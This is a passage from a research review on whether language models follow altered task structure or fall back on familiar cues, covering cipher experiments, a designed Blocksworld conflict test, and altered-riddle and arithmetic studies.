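| Keep the cues and change the structure | The model gives the familiar answer | The model follows the new structure | The model makes errors, but few match the familiar answer |

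These predictions are tendencies, and a model may fit different columns on different tasks. The first three diagnostics are the easiest to run but the least decisive, because reliance on cues and heavier processing demands can produce much the same results.

Researchers have used fresh codes in several areas, including binary operations and linguistics puzzles. *ICL CIPHERS* adds evidence that models can learn a random code from examples. It replaced 60% of the vocabulary in product reviews and asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each review was positive. With 50 solved examples, the model was 82.6% accurate when each word always had the same replacement and 72.5% accurate when the replacements varied at random. With five examples, the difference was only 4.7 points. On two of the other three datasets, the difference never exceeded about three points. It was no larger for a model with 70 billion parameters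 than for the 8B model.

In the same experiments, accuracy on the reviews fell smoothly as the consistent cipher covered more of the vocabulary. The graded planning test with Qwen 2.5-72B also showed no sudden drop. Such a decline could come from the increasing difficulty of working with the re-encoded text or from the gradual loss of many small cues.

The best way to test the effect of a key is to give the same problems with and without it. Golikov and colleagues always provided decoding instructions, as did De Leeuw and colleagues for their disguised sums, so neither study shows how much the instructions helped. Hao, Wan and Zhai (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested a different kind of help. They took advanced mathematics problems that a model had solved in their original form but failed after a change of surface form, and had it retry each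 one both with the opening of an expert's solution and without help. When only one of the two attempts succeeded, it was the one with the expert opening in 90 cases and the one without help in 28.

The opening of the model's own earlier solution, converted to the new names, did not clearly help, so the expert's plan seems to have mattered more than having a start in the new vocabulary. This suggests that many of the models had failed to find a workable plan in the new form. But 55% to 60% of the failures remained even with the expert opening, and a good opening would make almost any hard problem easier.

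Teaching a rule in one code and testing it in another has a precedent in psychology. *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000) had people solve a version of the puzzle about moving objects and then one about changing sizes. Practice gave no benefit on the first attempt at the new version, but a benefit developed gradually and was clear by the third attempt. A single attempt would not have revealed it, yet most tests of language models allow only one attempt at each re-encoded problem.

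Li and Webb swapped the roles of words in small models they had trained themselves, and Ma and colleagues trained a larger model on disguised problems but then changed the task as well as the symbols. Nobody appears to have let a leading model practise invented rules under one set of names and then measured its progress with the same rules under another. A comparison group that practised with scrambled answers, the control that Yun and colleagues used, would separate learning the rules from getting used to the format.

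Beger and colleagues asked models to state their rules for grid puzzles and found both correct grids with unintended rules and incorrect grids with intended rules. In the Tower of Hanoi study, people's explanations had no simple relation to how well they did on the next version, which is a reason for caution about relying on stated rules. Researchers have also intervened on the internal representations of Llama3-70B during simple pattern tasks and of QwQ-32B during planning.

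### The conflict test

A conflict test uses a counterfactual task, like those in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, to find out whether familiar cues override a changed structure. An invented example is a planning problem with two blocks, where B is on A and the goal is to have A on B. The hand can pick up, put down and unstack blocks as usual, but when it stacks a block on another, the block it is holding slides underneath. The prompt states this change clearly.

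In ordinary Blocksworld, the solution has four steps: unstack B from A, put down B, pick up A, and stack A on B. Under the altered rule, the last step slides A under B, which recreates the starting position. The correct plan is to unstack B from A and then stack B on A, which slides B underneath and leaves A on top. This plan sounds pointless in ordinary language, so a solver guided by the action names is unlikely to find it.

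No renaming can turn the rules of ordinary Blocksworld into the altered rules. In ordinary Blocksworld, unstacking a block undoes stacking it. Under the altered rule, stacking B on A leaves A on top, so unstacking then puts A in the hand instead of B.

To find out whether the names cause a failure, a tester also needs versions with new names:

| Names | Stacking rule | Shortest correct plan |
|---|---|---|
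| Familiar | Usual | unstack B from A, put down B, pick up A, stack A on B |
| Familiar | Altered | unstack B from A, stack B on A |
| New | Usual | drib B A, tesk B, morl A, vanp A B |
| New | Altered | drib B A, vanp B A |

Suppose a model solves the usual-rule version with both familiar and new names, and the altered version with new names, but gives the four-step plan for the altered version with familiar names. The familiar names must be interfering, since the model can follow the altered rule without them. If it fails the altered version with both sets of names, the rule may be too hard. If it fails only with new names, it probably needs the familiar ones, or the new ones are hard to keep track of. The length of the plan can't explain a failure under the altered rule, because the correct plan is shorter.

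A real test would need many problems, with more blocks and several rule changes. It would mix usual and altered rules so that a model couldn't succeed by always choosing the odd-looking plan. It should also check comprehension by asking which block is on top after a single stacking action. The planning studies with renamed actions did not test this kind of conflict.

Researchers have run conflict tests in other areas. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* includes an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens a losing door and offers the contestant a chance to switch. The contestant should switch in the famous version but not in the altered one, where several models still recommended switching.

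How often a model gives the familiar answer is more informative than accuracy alone. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic, shows the model solved examples, and counts the answers that would be right in ordinary arithmetic. Qwen2.5 32B partly adapted to the new rules but still gave the ordinary answer more often than chance would explain. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, gave ordinary answers most often after seeing 32 examples, when its format errors were also at their lowest (20.1%, down from 61.5%). Ordinary answers may have increased only because more of the model's answers were readable, so a tester should also calculate the share of familiar answers among the readable ones.

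*ReverseMath* (2026) rewrites mathematics problems to ask for a different quantity and finds that models sometimes return the original answer. In one case the original answer was 20 and the new one was −1. The model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, reasonably objected that a number of feet can't be negative, and then wrote that 100 − |−1| was 20, although it is 99. The model could evidently do the new calculation, so returning the original answer doesn't prove that a model can't follow the new structure. Models returned original answers more often on older sets of problems, which fits the idea that they remembered them.

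The most detailed conflict test uses riddles. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, took 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the horse. In the altered version the cowboy leaves on Monday, and there is nothing to explain except that Monday comes three days after Friday. The researchers put both versions to nine models, ten times each, and gave each of 100 adults a selection of six. Accuracies are in per cent:

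| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick. To test for memorization, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Differences in how hard the riddles are would not produce these opposite effects, so this is good evidence that familiar wording evoked the answer.

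The altered question still asks how the situation is possible, which prompts the solver to look for something strange. People did well with the same wording, but their result is less impressive because someone who took every question literally would get nearly all the altered riddles right. The study also has no version with both unfamiliar wording and altered content, which would correspond to the last row in the blocks example.

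None of the nine models used extended reasoning, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the large majority of the altered riddles literally. Each of the other eight treated the riddle as a trick question in more than a third of its answers. Extended reasoning might have helped them detect the change.
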